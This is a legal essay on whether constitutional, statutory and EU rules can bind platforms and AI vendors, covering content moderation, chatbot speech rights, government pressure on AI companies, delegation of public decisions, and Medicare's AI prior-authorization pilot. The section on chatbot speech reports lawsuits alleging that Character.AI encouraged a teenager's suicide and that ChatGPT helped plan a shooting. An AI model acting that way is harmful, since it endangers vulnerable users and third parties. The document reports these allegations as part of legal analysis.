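PragerU, which makes conservative videos, argued that the First Amendment applied to YouTube after the site hid several dozen of its videos from people using Restricted Mode, an optional filter for mature content. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that YouTube is a private forum despite its ubiquity, according to Justia's *Prager University v. Google LLC* (2020). It followed *Halleck*, a case about public access television in which the Supreme Court held that hosting other people's speech is not a traditional,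 exclusive function of government. The law professor Goldman, in *YouTube Isn’t a State Actor (DUH)*, thought the answer was obvious.

PragerU had a point about YouTube's power, since a video that YouTube hides may lose most of its audience. But few users would want the consequences of a PragerU win. Government generally may not suppress lawful speech because it dislikes the viewpoint. If the same rule bound companies, YouTube would have to leave up a good deal of racist abuse, and a chatbot developer could not tell its model to refuse to write racist propaganda while letting it write propaganda against racism.

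### When moderation is the company's own speech

A legislature could try to impose the duty by statute instead, as Florida and Texas both did in 2021. Texas barred the largest platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida restricted how platforms could treat political candidates and news organisations. Both states also required platforms to explain removals to affected users.

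In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to the Florida and Texas laws back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. The majority also said that when Facebook or YouTube applies its own standards to its main feed, it makes editorial choices that the First Amendment protects, much as a newspaper does. A law that forced a platform to show users pro-Nazi posts against its guidelines would interfere with that right, according to *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, by the privacy group EPIC. EPIC reads the decision narrowly and stresses that a state may still regulate moderation if it has a valid reason. Florida and Texas said they wanted to correct the balance of opinion on platforms, which is not a valid reason.

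A duty to explain a removal is less intrusive than a duty to carry the post. The Court told the lower courts to ask whether a required explanation unduly burdens the platform's own expression. A law that requires a company to name the rule a user broke has a reasonable chance of surviving, much better than one that requires it to defend the rule itself or to justify each of millions of removals in detail.

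The Court did not decide how to treat feeds that involve no editorial standard. In a footnote quoted by JOLT Digest, which a Harvard law journal publishes, it set aside algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online", giving people whatever they seem to want. Trial courts have since relied on the footnote to let cases proceed against Meta in the District of Columbia and TikTok in New York. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law on addictive feeds, ruling that a personalised feed for minors is a "mirror" of their interests and not protected speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*).

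First Amendment protection for AI moderation may depend on whether people or the AI decide what to remove. Justice Barrett wrote in *Moody* that if people decide to remove certain posts and build an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects that choice even when the algorithm does most of the deleting (quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*). She was less sure about a platform that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets the tool determine what counts as hateful.

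If a company writes detailed rules and its AI follows them, users can cite those rules to demand consistent treatment, but the company can also argue more convincingly that the results are its own expression. If the company leaves the decisions to the AI, its First Amendment defence is weaker, but users have fewer rules to hold it to.

### Whether a chatbot's answers are speech

The first ruling on chatbots came in May 2025, in a lawsuit against Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. A 14-year-old boy in Florida had killed himself after using it, and his mother sued the company and Google. The judge let most of her claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

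The judge wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. But as Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* points out, she did accept that the company could rely on its users' right to receive the output, so a later court could still protect chatbot answers for the sake of the people reading them.

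The case then settled. In July 2026 Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* found that courts had still given no definitive answer. OpenAI has since raised a First Amendment defence to a lawsuit by a widow who alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she opposes the defence.

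Companies also use the argument against regulation. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination that requires developers to disclose how they test for it. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued, arguing that the law would force it to change Grok's answers to suit the state's views on fairness, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. xAI also challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. A court ruled against it in September 2026 because it had waited almost three months to sue. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticises that reason.

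Opponents of constitutional protection for chatbot output argue that a language model strings words together by probability and does not intend to communicate anything. That is a good reason not to treat the model as a speaker, but it does not settle whether developers and users have speech rights in the output. EFF, a digital rights group, replies that the output can reflect their choices, and that without protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

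Each argument is persuasive for different outputs. A developer that deliberately trains a model to refuse a kind of request has made a choice much like a platform's content rule. It is harder to see whose expression a court would be protecting when a chatbot encourages a child to kill himself and nobody at the company intended or foresaw it. Even protected speech can lead to liability, such as for defamation or fraud.

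If chatbot output had no constitutional protection as speech, a legislature could more easily require companies to give reasons or treat users equally, but officials could also more easily dictate what the chatbot tells people. People who want chatbot companies to owe public-law duties should therefore be wary of arguing that the output is unprotected.

### Pressure from officials

A person has a stronger constitutional claim when a government official is responsible for a company's decision. Two Supreme Court cases from 2024 show what that person must establish.

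In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the gun-rights group sued Maria Vullo, New York's former chief regulator of insurers and banks. It alleged that she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed. Officials may criticise a viewpoint and try to persuade others to reject it, but they may not use threats to get a private company to suppress it. To distinguish persuasion from threats, courts look at the official's power over the company, the wording and tone of what the official said, whether the company took it as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

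In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five users sued over federal officials' pressure on social media companies about posts on COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Justice Barrett wrote for a majority of six, as AEI's *Going Granular with the Tech-Savvy Justice Barrett* notes. The majority rejected the claim for lack of standing without deciding whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. The users had not shown that a particular official's pressure caused a particular platform to restrict their posts, or that this was likely to happen to them again. The platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts and had begun doing so before much of the pressure.

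The NRA could describe a specific official, a specific threat and the company that received it. The users in *Murthy* had many emails but could not connect them closely enough to what happened to their own posts. The cases were also at different stages. The NRA's allegations only had to be plausible, while the *Murthy* plaintiffs needed evidence because they wanted an immediate order against future pressure.

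Even a successful claim of this kind usually binds only the official. A court can order the official to stop the pressure, but the company may keep the content rule. Damages are also uncertain. In 2025 a federal appeals court gave Vullo qualified immunity because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

Government pressure could be even harder to trace in AI models. Suppose a state official tells a company to stop its chatbot criticising a ballot measure or face an investigation, and the next day the company adds a line to the model's standing instructions. A user who obtained the message and the dated instruction would have a case that looks like *Vullo*. If the company retrained the model instead, the effect might appear in only some conversations, and the company could attribute it to a general safety policy. Social media users can usually see that a post has been removed, but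 someone who gets a bland or one-sided answer from a chatbot may never know that it could have answered differently.

### Pressure through purchasing

Officials can also influence models by deciding which ones to buy. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply it. Vought directs the White House budget office, and his memo requires new federal contracts for language models to address two principles:

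- **Truth-seeking.** A model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

An agency must at least ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, published model documentation, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. It may also ask for the model's standing instructions, the kinds of output its filters block, the results of bias tests, and any changes the company made to comply with foreign regulations. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract for default.

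The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) added the requirements to its own purchasing policy. Hickok (2026) objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and does little to scrutinise existing contracts.

A government can set standards for the tools its staff use. Nobody would think an agency violated the First Amendment by refusing to buy a chatbot that gave partisan answers to people asking about their benefits. The constitutional risk grows when officials use the contract to control what the company tells everyone else. In a 2013 case about funding for groups that fight AIDS, the Supreme Court held that Congress could limit how the groups spent federal money but could not make them adopt the government's view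 on prostitution.

As written, the memo stays mostly on the permitted side of that line, because it covers models that agencies buy and lets a vendor meet the principles with settings for one customer. But a company may find it cheaper to change the model for all its customers. The word "ideological" is also vague enough that officials could use it to punish answers they dislike. The executive order gives "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) as its example of a dogma, although the memo omits the example when it restates the principle. A vendor would have a stronger case if an agency objected only to answers that leaned one way, or threatened the vendor's contract over the version it sells to the public.

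### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Two courts have disagreed about when a purchasing dispute becomes punishment for speech. In late 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. On 26 February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. The department then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

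In August a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that this was illegal retaliation. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she accepted that the department may choose its AI vendor. Courts give the government more leeway over speech when it manages its own contracts, but she held that a ban reaching contractors' unrelated business went far beyond that leeway. She relied on *Vullo* to reject the argument that a dispute over contract terms involves no speech, and also relied on an internal memo that attributed the increased risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

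In September a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the department's designation under a different statute. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the department excluded Anthropic because it refused to accept the contract term. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the department kept awarding it work, and the talks had continued after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January. Judge Henderson dissented on the ground that the statute did not authorise the designation, and did not address the First Amendment question.

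The history supports both sides. Anthropic had spoken out for years without reprisal, but it had also kept its usage limits for about two years while the department gave it high security clearance. In February, a deadline, a refusal and a public argument all came within a few days, so the timing alone cannot show whether the government was responding to the refusal or to the speech. The deadline, which concerned only the contract term, is the best evidence for the D.C. Circuit's reading. The memo's complaints about the press, and a ban much wider than a change of supplier would need, are the best evidence for the California judge's.

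Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely. Meanwhile, the ruling may make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. A win for either side would not settle whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are speech. The California judge left that question open, as Guariglia (2026) notes in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, written for EFF, which filed briefs supporting the company.

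These cases protect the company from the government. They do little for the public if the company gives in to a government demand to alter its model, because the company then has no reason to sue and the model's users may never hear about the demand.

### Proposals to bind companies anyway

Some scholars would apply constitutional values to companies without calling them state actors. This approach is known as digital constitutionalism, and Nicolas Suzor, an Australian law professor, is a leading advocate of it. He judges platforms by rule-of-law standards: whether users have meaningfully consented to the rules, whether the rules are clear and the company applies them equally, and whether users get a fair process when the company acts against them. He studied the terms of 14 large platforms and found that they gave the companies very wide discretion.

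This gives critics a way to show that a ban was arbitrary even if it was legal. It also avoids the problem with extending *Marsh*, because a company could keep a rule against racist abuse as long as it enforced the rule fairly. But a banned user cannot enforce a standard of legitimacy. If a US legislature made it law, companies would invoke *Moody*, especially against any duty that affected which speech they carry. Constitutional language may also make a company's power look more legitimate than it is.

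Kate Klonick, an American law professor, described platforms as "the new governors" in a 2018 article of that name. She studied how platforms wrote and enforced their content rules, and found that American free speech norms, a sense of corporate responsibility and the need to keep users had shaped those rules. She opposed treating platforms as state actors and wanted them to be more accountable to their users. Commercial pressure works when many users object to the same rule, but it works poorly for a small or unpopular group. It may work worse for chatbots, because users cannot easily compare the answers they each receive.

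An outside review body can give moderation decisions some independence from the company, and Meta's Oversight Board has shown that this can matter. In 2021 the Board upheld Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook but rejected its indefinite length, which Meta's rules did not provide for. Meta then set a two-year term. But the Board decides only a tiny share of disputes over Meta's moderation and cannot block policy changes. In January 2025 Meta announced that it was ending its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosening its rules on hate speech. The Board later criticised the changes as hasty.

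A similar board for chatbots would have to test the model rather than wait for appeals, since many people would not know they had received a filtered answer. It could, for example, ask the same political question from opposite sides. It would also have to inspect a sample of refusals, and it would need access to the model's instructions and the power to have them changed.

AI companies have also begun to publish rule books. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out the values and priorities the company trains the model to follow. Outsiders can use these documents to check whether a refusal was a mistake by the model or something the company intended, which a Houston teacher could not do with her rating.

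But the company writes the rule book, can rewrite it and decides what happens when a model departs from it. Training does not guarantee that a model will follow the rules, and users will struggle to enforce a general promise in court. When PragerU argued that YouTube's public statements about its commitment to free expression were false advertising, the Ninth Circuit dismissed them as puffery, meaning claims too vague for anyone to rely on. A specific promise, such as a right to have a person review every account ban within a week, would be easier to enforce, so lawyers may advise companies against making one.

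### What European users can demand

The European Union's Digital Services Act takes a more direct route. It gives users procedural rights against online services without asking whether the service resembles a state. The main duties are these:

| Article | What the company must do | Which services |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Explain its content rules and how it enforces them, including any use of algorithms; enforce them objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights | All intermediary services |
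| 17 | Tell an affected user what it restricted, the facts and rule it relied on, whether it used automation and how to appeal | Hosting services, which store users' content |
| 20 | Offer free internal complaints for at least six months, and not decide them by automation alone | Online platforms, except small firms |
| 21 | Engage with a certified outside body if the user takes the dispute there | Online platforms, except small firms |

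If YouTube removes a video in France, the person who posted it can therefore demand much of what procedural due process would require of an American agency. If the user takes the dispute to an outside body, its decision does not bind the platform, but the user can still go to court. A platform that loses generally pays the body's fees, while users pay little or nothing.

Outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People with strong cases are more likely to pursue them, so this does not mean that half of all removals are wrong. But it does suggest that many users who gave up after the platform's own decision would have had a good chance of changing it. There are also very few disputes compared with removals, so most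 mistakes never reach anyone outside the company.

The Act fits chatbots poorly. It defines an online platform as a service that stores users' content and distributes it to the public. An ordinary private conversation with a chatbot is not distributed to the public, so Articles 20 and 21 probably do not cover it. If a chatbot counts as a hosting service because it stores users' conversations, Article 17 could require the company to give reasons when it suspends an account. It is much less clear that declining to answer one question counts as a restriction under that article.

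The Act applies more easily to a chatbot built into a social network. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the Act into how X had deployed Grok. ChatGPT's search feature could also fall under the Act's strictest rules, which apply to search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, since OpenAI has reported about 120 million for the feature. Those rules require a company to assess the risks its service poses to society, including to freedom of expression, and to pay for independent audits. They would not by themselves give a user whose request was refused the right to an explanation or an appeal.

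## Testing whether the government could hand the decision over

Even a purely private company can lose its role in a government programme if the government had no right to give it that role. A claimant who loses on state action can therefore still challenge the delegation.

### From coal prices to phone bills

The federal rule, the private nondelegation doctrine, grew out of two disputes about coal. In the first, Congress had let the largest producers and the miners agree on wages and hours that also bound smaller producers. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the rules were made by private parties whose interests were often opposed to those of the businesses they regulated.

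Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court upheld part of an amended version of the law. Boards of coal producers now proposed minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. The producers still did much of the work, but under the commission's "authority and surveillance", a phrase courts have used as the test ever since.

The latest case is *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Phone companies must pay into a fund that makes phone and internet service more widely available. A private non-profit estimates the fund's costs and the companies' revenues, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses those figures to set what each company pays. The challengers said the FCC rubber-stamped the non-profit's numbers. The Court replied that it was enough if the recommendations could not take effect without the agency's approval,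 "regardless of how freely given", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026).

This strongly favors AI vendors. Reviewers often accept wrong advice from a machine, but under *Consumers' Research* an official's approval can satisfy the doctrine even if she gives it almost automatically. A challenger could reply that the non-profit made no policy and was "just doing arithmetic", whereas a vendor that picks the cut-off score for a fraud model does make policy. That reply is unlikely to succeed on its own, because the coal boards in *Sunshine Anthracite* proposed prices, which are also policy, and the Court accepted that.

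### Two reasons for the rule

The private nondelegation doctrine protects the separation of powers. The Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress and law enforcement to the President, so a private company cannot hold either power independently, but it can help exercise them under an agency's supervision.

Due process limits delegation for a different reason, which was the basis of *Carter Coal*. People should not lose liberty or property through the decision of someone who gains from the loss, and supervision does not fully remove that conflict of interest. A vendor that keeps a share of the money it saves the government can be challenged on due process grounds even if officials watch it closely. A charity with no financial stake could pass this test and still have too much unsupervised power.

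Only the due process reason reliably applies to the states, because the federal Constitution largely leaves each state to divide its own powers. In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928), the Supreme Court struck down a Seattle requirement that let neighbouring landowners block a home for elderly poor people by withholding consent, because the owners could refuse for selfish or arbitrary reasons.

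### The split over horse racing

The hardest modern cases concern the regulation of horse racing. In 2020 Congress gave a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to oversee it.

At first the FTC could check only whether the Authority's proposed rules were consistent with the statute. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's views. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down that arrangement in 2022. Congress then let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, and both the Fifth and Sixth Circuits now accept the rulemaking system.

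Courts disagree about enforcement. In June 2026, Judge Duncan held for the Fifth Circuit in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that the enforcement provisions are invalid on their face, meaning in every application. The Authority can investigate, search, charge and fine people without asking the FTC. It can also sue for an injunction, and the statute gives the FTC no part in that decision.

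In *State of Oklahoma v. United States*, the Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025, holding that the FTC has the final say. Both an FTC judge and the FTC itself can review any penalty afresh. The court also thought the FTC could use its rulemaking power to control investigations or require permission before any enforcement action.

Oklahoma and its allies asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, while the Authority and the federal government asked it to review the Fifth Circuit's. All these petitions were pending on 8 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) urges the Court to use the Fifth Circuit case to settle the enforcement question.

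Gulf Coast Racing, a racetrack company, also argues that the Authority's directors hold so much federal power that the government must appoint them as it appoints federal officers. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument because the Authority is private under *Lebron*, the Amtrak case. Berry (2026) sides with the racetrack in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. An ordinary AI contractor is less exposed to this argument because its role comes from a contract that will end rather than a continuing position created by statute.

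### Why approval has to come first

An investigation affects someone from the moment it begins, whereas a proposed rule has no effect until an agency adopts it. Duncan illustrates this with a city that lets car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets. The police department and the mayor can review the tickets later, but anyone would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the speed limit, even if the mayor cancelled every fine.

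In one actual case, the Authority's investigators searched a veterinarian's trailer and found two buckets of a substance that had been banned two weeks earlier. He had bought it long before the ban and forgotten it was there. He was fined $5,000 and barred from practice for 14 months. An FTC judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

Penalties also take effect immediately unless the judge or the FTC suspends them, and an accused person may settle before the case reaches the FTC. By June 2026 the Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings. Later FTC review can correct a fine, but it cannot undo a search or make up for cases that nobody appeals.

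The government's best reply is that the challengers attacked the whole statute, so a single valid use of it defeats their challenge. The Department of Justice gives the example of the Authority watching a video of a race and finding that a jockey struck a horse too often. The FTC could watch the same video and decide for itself, which would make the Authority's finding only a recommendation. This argument works only if the penalty waits for the FTC's decision, because a finding that has already led to the jockey's suspension is more than a recommendation.

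The government also points out that the Authority has never issued a subpoena or sought an injunction. In December 2025 the FTC approved a rule requiring the Authority to get the FTC's permission before doing either. That rule removes much of the practical danger, but Duncan answers that an agency cannot use a rule to change a division of power that Congress wrote into the statute.

The Fifth Circuit has the better argument on the need for prior approval. *Consumers' Research* relied on the fact that the non-profit's figures had no effect until the FCC acted, whereas a search plainly has an effect before the FTC acts. The Sixth Circuit is more persuasive on the remedy, because some uses of the statute seem harmless and a court could deal with the others case by case. Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring the FTC to approve searches, charges and lawsuits in advance.

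Duncan contrasts the Authority with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission can enforce the rules itself, take over enforcement from that body and remove its directors for cause. An agency that hires an AI vendor would be in a similarly strong position if it could run the programme without the vendor, but in a much weaker one if nobody on its staff could.

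### What governs state programmes

States make most of the eligibility decisions discussed so far, including those about Medicaid care and unemployment benefits. Whether a state may hand such a decision to a company depends mainly on its own constitution, and state courts vary widely in how strictly they apply it.

Texas has one of the most detailed tests. Its legislature had let cotton growers set up a private foundation to eradicate the boll weevil, a beetle that destroys cotton. The foundation could charge growers for the programme and enter their land. In *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court held that the legislature had given the foundation too much power, and listed eight factors for judging delegations of power to private bodies. The table applies them to an imagined Texas company whose software sets hours of home care, as the Arkansas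 formula did for Tammy Dobbs.

| Factor | The home-care company |
|---|---|
| Does a state body meaningfully review what the company does? | Only if officials examine the scores before approving them |
| Do the people affected have adequate representation in the decisions? | Usually not |
| Does the company only make rules, or also apply them to individuals? | It does both if it designs the formula and runs it |
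| Does it have a financial or personal interest that may conflict with its public role? | That depends on how the state pays it |
| Can it define crimes or impose criminal penalties? | No |
| Is the delegation narrow in duration, extent and subject? | The subject is narrow, but the contract may run for years |
| Does the company have special qualifications? | In software, yes; in disability care, perhaps not |
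| Has the legislature given it adequate standards? | Not if the statute says only to assess "need" |

Courts weigh these factors rather than count them. The Texas court also advised judges to read delegations narrowly where possible in order to uphold them. Even so, the Texas demand for meaningful review is stricter than the federal rule. An official who approved every score without looking might satisfy *Consumers' Research*, but her approvals would be poor evidence of meaningful review in Texas.

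The company's best defence may be that it received no power. If the legislature or the agency wrote the formula and the company only coded it, the state made the decision and used a contractor's tool to carry it out. In Michigan, for example, the unemployment agency wrote the logic trees that FAST coded. The defence is weaker for a company that chose how much each disability should count.

Federal funding conditions can also limit what a state may delegate. Federal law on food assistance has long required public employees hired under merit rules to certify which households qualify. A state that let a vendor's system make that decision could violate the federal condition even if its own constitution allowed the delegation.

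### Limits on federal agencies and their contractors

In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the D.C. Circuit held that a federal agency may normally delegate decisions to its own staff but needs clear permission from Congress to delegate them to anyone else. The FCC had let state regulators decide when established phone companies must share parts of their networks with competitors. Outsiders may gather facts and give advice, but the agency may not rubber-stamp their decisions and call them advice.

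*U.S. Telecom* can be reconciled with *Consumers' Research* because it concerned what a particular statute allowed, not what the Constitution allows. A claimant who cannot win on the Constitution might therefore still argue that Congress told the agency to decide and that the agency let its vendor do so. After *Consumers' Research*, it is unsettled how far courts will go in checking whether the official who signed a decision actually made it.

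Federal contracting rules also bar agencies from contracting out "inherently governmental" functions, which a 1998 statute defines as those so closely related to the public interest that federal employees must perform them. The White House budget office's 2011 guidance treats a function as inherently governmental if it involves discretion that commits the government to a course of action. A contractor may develop options within limits that officials have set, provided the officials can override the contractor.

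The guidance also warns that a contractor's work can become so extensive, or so close to the final product, that it effectively pre-empts the officials' decision. This describes the danger of AI recommendations better than the constitutional test does. But the rule mostly concerns agencies, their contractors and the officials who oversee them, and someone who has lost a benefit can seldom enforce it in court.

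### Judging the arrangement instead of the company

Gillian Metzger's article "Privatization as Delegation" (2003) argues that delegation should be the main constitutional question whenever government relies on private parties. Under her proposal, courts would ask whether the government has kept the parties it empowers adequately accountable, instead of whether a company is a state actor.

Metzger's proposal responds to an odd incentive in the existing tests, which discourage governments from supervising contractors closely because supervision makes it easier to call the contractor a state actor. In Michigan, shared offices and daily supervision helped the claimants. Under her approach, close supervision would count in favour of the arrangement, as long as it protected the people affected.

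A court would first ask whether the company uses government power over other people on the government's behalf. A firm that decides who gets benefits does, but one that cleans the benefits office does not. The court would then ask whether there are adequate safeguards. The government could choose which to provide, such as agency supervision, a hearing before an independent official or a workable remedy in state law. If the safeguards were inadequate, the delegation would be unconstitutional, even if the company itself owed no constitutional duties.

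This test fits the Arkansas case well. Arkansas would have had to show that somebody could explain and correct Dobbs's score, which nobody could do at first. She would not have had to prove that the software company was a state actor.

The proposal's weakness is that judges would have to decide how good an appeals process must be to count as "adequate", and a state could point to one that few people manage to use. Striking down an arrangement also does not compensate anyone the company has already harmed. Courts have not replaced the state-action tests with Metzger's, so for now a claimant can use her argument to support a due process or delegation claim but cannot rely on it alone.

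Other scholars of privatisation would intervene at different points. Jody Freeman argues that government can use contracts to extend public duties to private companies, so outsourcing may spread public values as well as weaken them. Martha Minow wants service providers that receive public money to be publicly accountable, whether they are businesses, charities or religious groups. Both approaches depend on officials being willing to write demanding conditions and check that they are met.

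In *Outsourcing Sovereignty* (2007), Paul Verkuil argues that government officials must retain the important policy judgments and that agencies need enough skilled staff to make them. His point about staff is especially relevant to AI, because an agency that cannot understand a vendor's model cannot supervise or replace it.

### Three ways to use a vendor's AI

Suppose a federal agency hires the vendor from the earlier fraud example. The vendor controls the model and its cut-off. The model flags 500 claims, of which 290 are honest.

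**An official approves each stopped payment.** This is the safest arrangement under the federal doctrine because the vendor only recommends. A court would probably uphold it under *Consumers' Research* even if one official approved all 500 in an afternoon. A claimant would do better to argue that the statute required the agency itself to decide, or that the household did not get a fair hearing. Under Metzger's approach, approvals at that speed would be good evidence that supervision had failed, though a quick and independent appeal might make up for it.

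**The payment stops unless the household appeals.** If 50 of the 500 households appeal, the agency examines only those 50 cases. The Sixth Circuit's reasoning supports this arrangement as long as the agency can look at each appeal afresh. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning counts against it because the household loses its money before any official acts. Delaying the cut until the appeal deadline passes would help the households that appeal, but the others would still lose their payments without an agency decision, and it is hard to describe an agency's silence as its "say-so".

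For Metzger, much would depend on why the 450 did not appeal. Since more than half of the flagged claims are honest, it is much more likely that people did not understand the notice or could not gather the evidence in time than that most of them had no case. Most might have had no case if the notice was clear and an appeal took ten minutes.

**The vendor's system starts enforcement itself.** It demands bank records, opens fraud cases and issues penalties, and the agency reviews only contested penalties. This arrangement is the closest to the horse-racing scheme and the most vulnerable to challenge. Software makes the problem worse because it can send thousands of demands before an official has reviewed one. The arrangement would also be hard to reconcile with the contracting rules, since opening a case and choosing a penalty both involve discretion on the government's behalf.

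The vendor could still search the data and give officials a list of suspicious claims. An official would choose which cases to open, and would sign each demand for records. This takes more staff time, but it moves the approval to the point where the household is first affected. Metzger's approach would support the same change and also require a way for people to correct errors in the list.

### Asking the legislature first

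Agencies usually buy AI, so elected representatives may never debate a system that changes who gets benefits. A recent proposal would require legislatures to approve major government deployments of AI before they begin. Some cities already do something similar for surveillance. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance, for example, requires city departments to get approval from the elected Board of Supervisors before acquiring surveillance technology.

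A vote would make someone publicly responsible for the choice. It could also supply the standards that courts look for under the Texas test, such as which errors are tolerable and what an official must review. In the fraud example, legislators could see before the vote how each cut-off would affect honest households.

But legislative approval does not make every delegation lawful. Congress approved the wage agreements in *Carter Coal* and the horse-racing scheme. Legislators may also know little about the system beyond what the vendor tells them, and a model can change after the vote. If every small purchase needed a vote, agencies would wait months for harmless tools and legislators would stop reading the proposals.

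The requirement would be most useful for systems that stop payments, open investigations or impose penalties on large numbers of people. The approval should name the official who makes the final decision and expire after a fixed period. A new cut-off that affected many more people, or a change that removed human review, should require another vote.

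## Medicare's AI reviewers and payment by savings

In Medicare's six-state pilot, private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments, and they earn a share of the savings when they refuse payment. The pilot is open to an objection similar to the one the Supreme Court raised in *Carter Coal*, that private parties were making rules from which they stood to gain.

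The pilot's full name is the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, launched it on 1 January 2026 and plans to continue it until the end of 2031, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. It applies to traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. Private insurers, including those that run Medicare Advantage plans, routinely require approval before treatment, known as prior authorization. Traditional Medicare rarely has, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026).

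CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider Factsheet* lists one company for each state: Zyter in Arizona, Genzeon in New Jersey, Innovaccer in Ohio, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Cohere Health in Texas and Virtix Health in Washington. The companies review 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS considers these services prone to waste or fraud and tried to leave out any that patients need urgently.

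### Who decides at each step

Suppose a doctor in Texas wants to repair a patient's fractured vertebra. The steps below come from CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) and *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025).

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The doctor sends the patient's records to the company, directly or through the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims | The company, which can dismiss a request with missing or invalid details |
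| Review | The company normally has three days, or two if delay could endanger the patient | AI alone may approve, but one of the company's clinicians must review any denial |
| Resubmission | The doctor can try again any number of times and ask to speak to a clinician with relevant expertise | The same company |
| Treatment without approval | The doctor treats the patient anyway and bills Medicare | The claims contractor, which denies the bill without a new medical review |
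| Appeal | The doctor or patient appeals the denied bill | The claims contractor at first, then outside reviewers and judges |

A doctor can also skip the request and treat the patient. The claims contractor then holds the bill while the company checks the records. CMS describes the model as voluntary, but the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that it is voluntary only for the companies.

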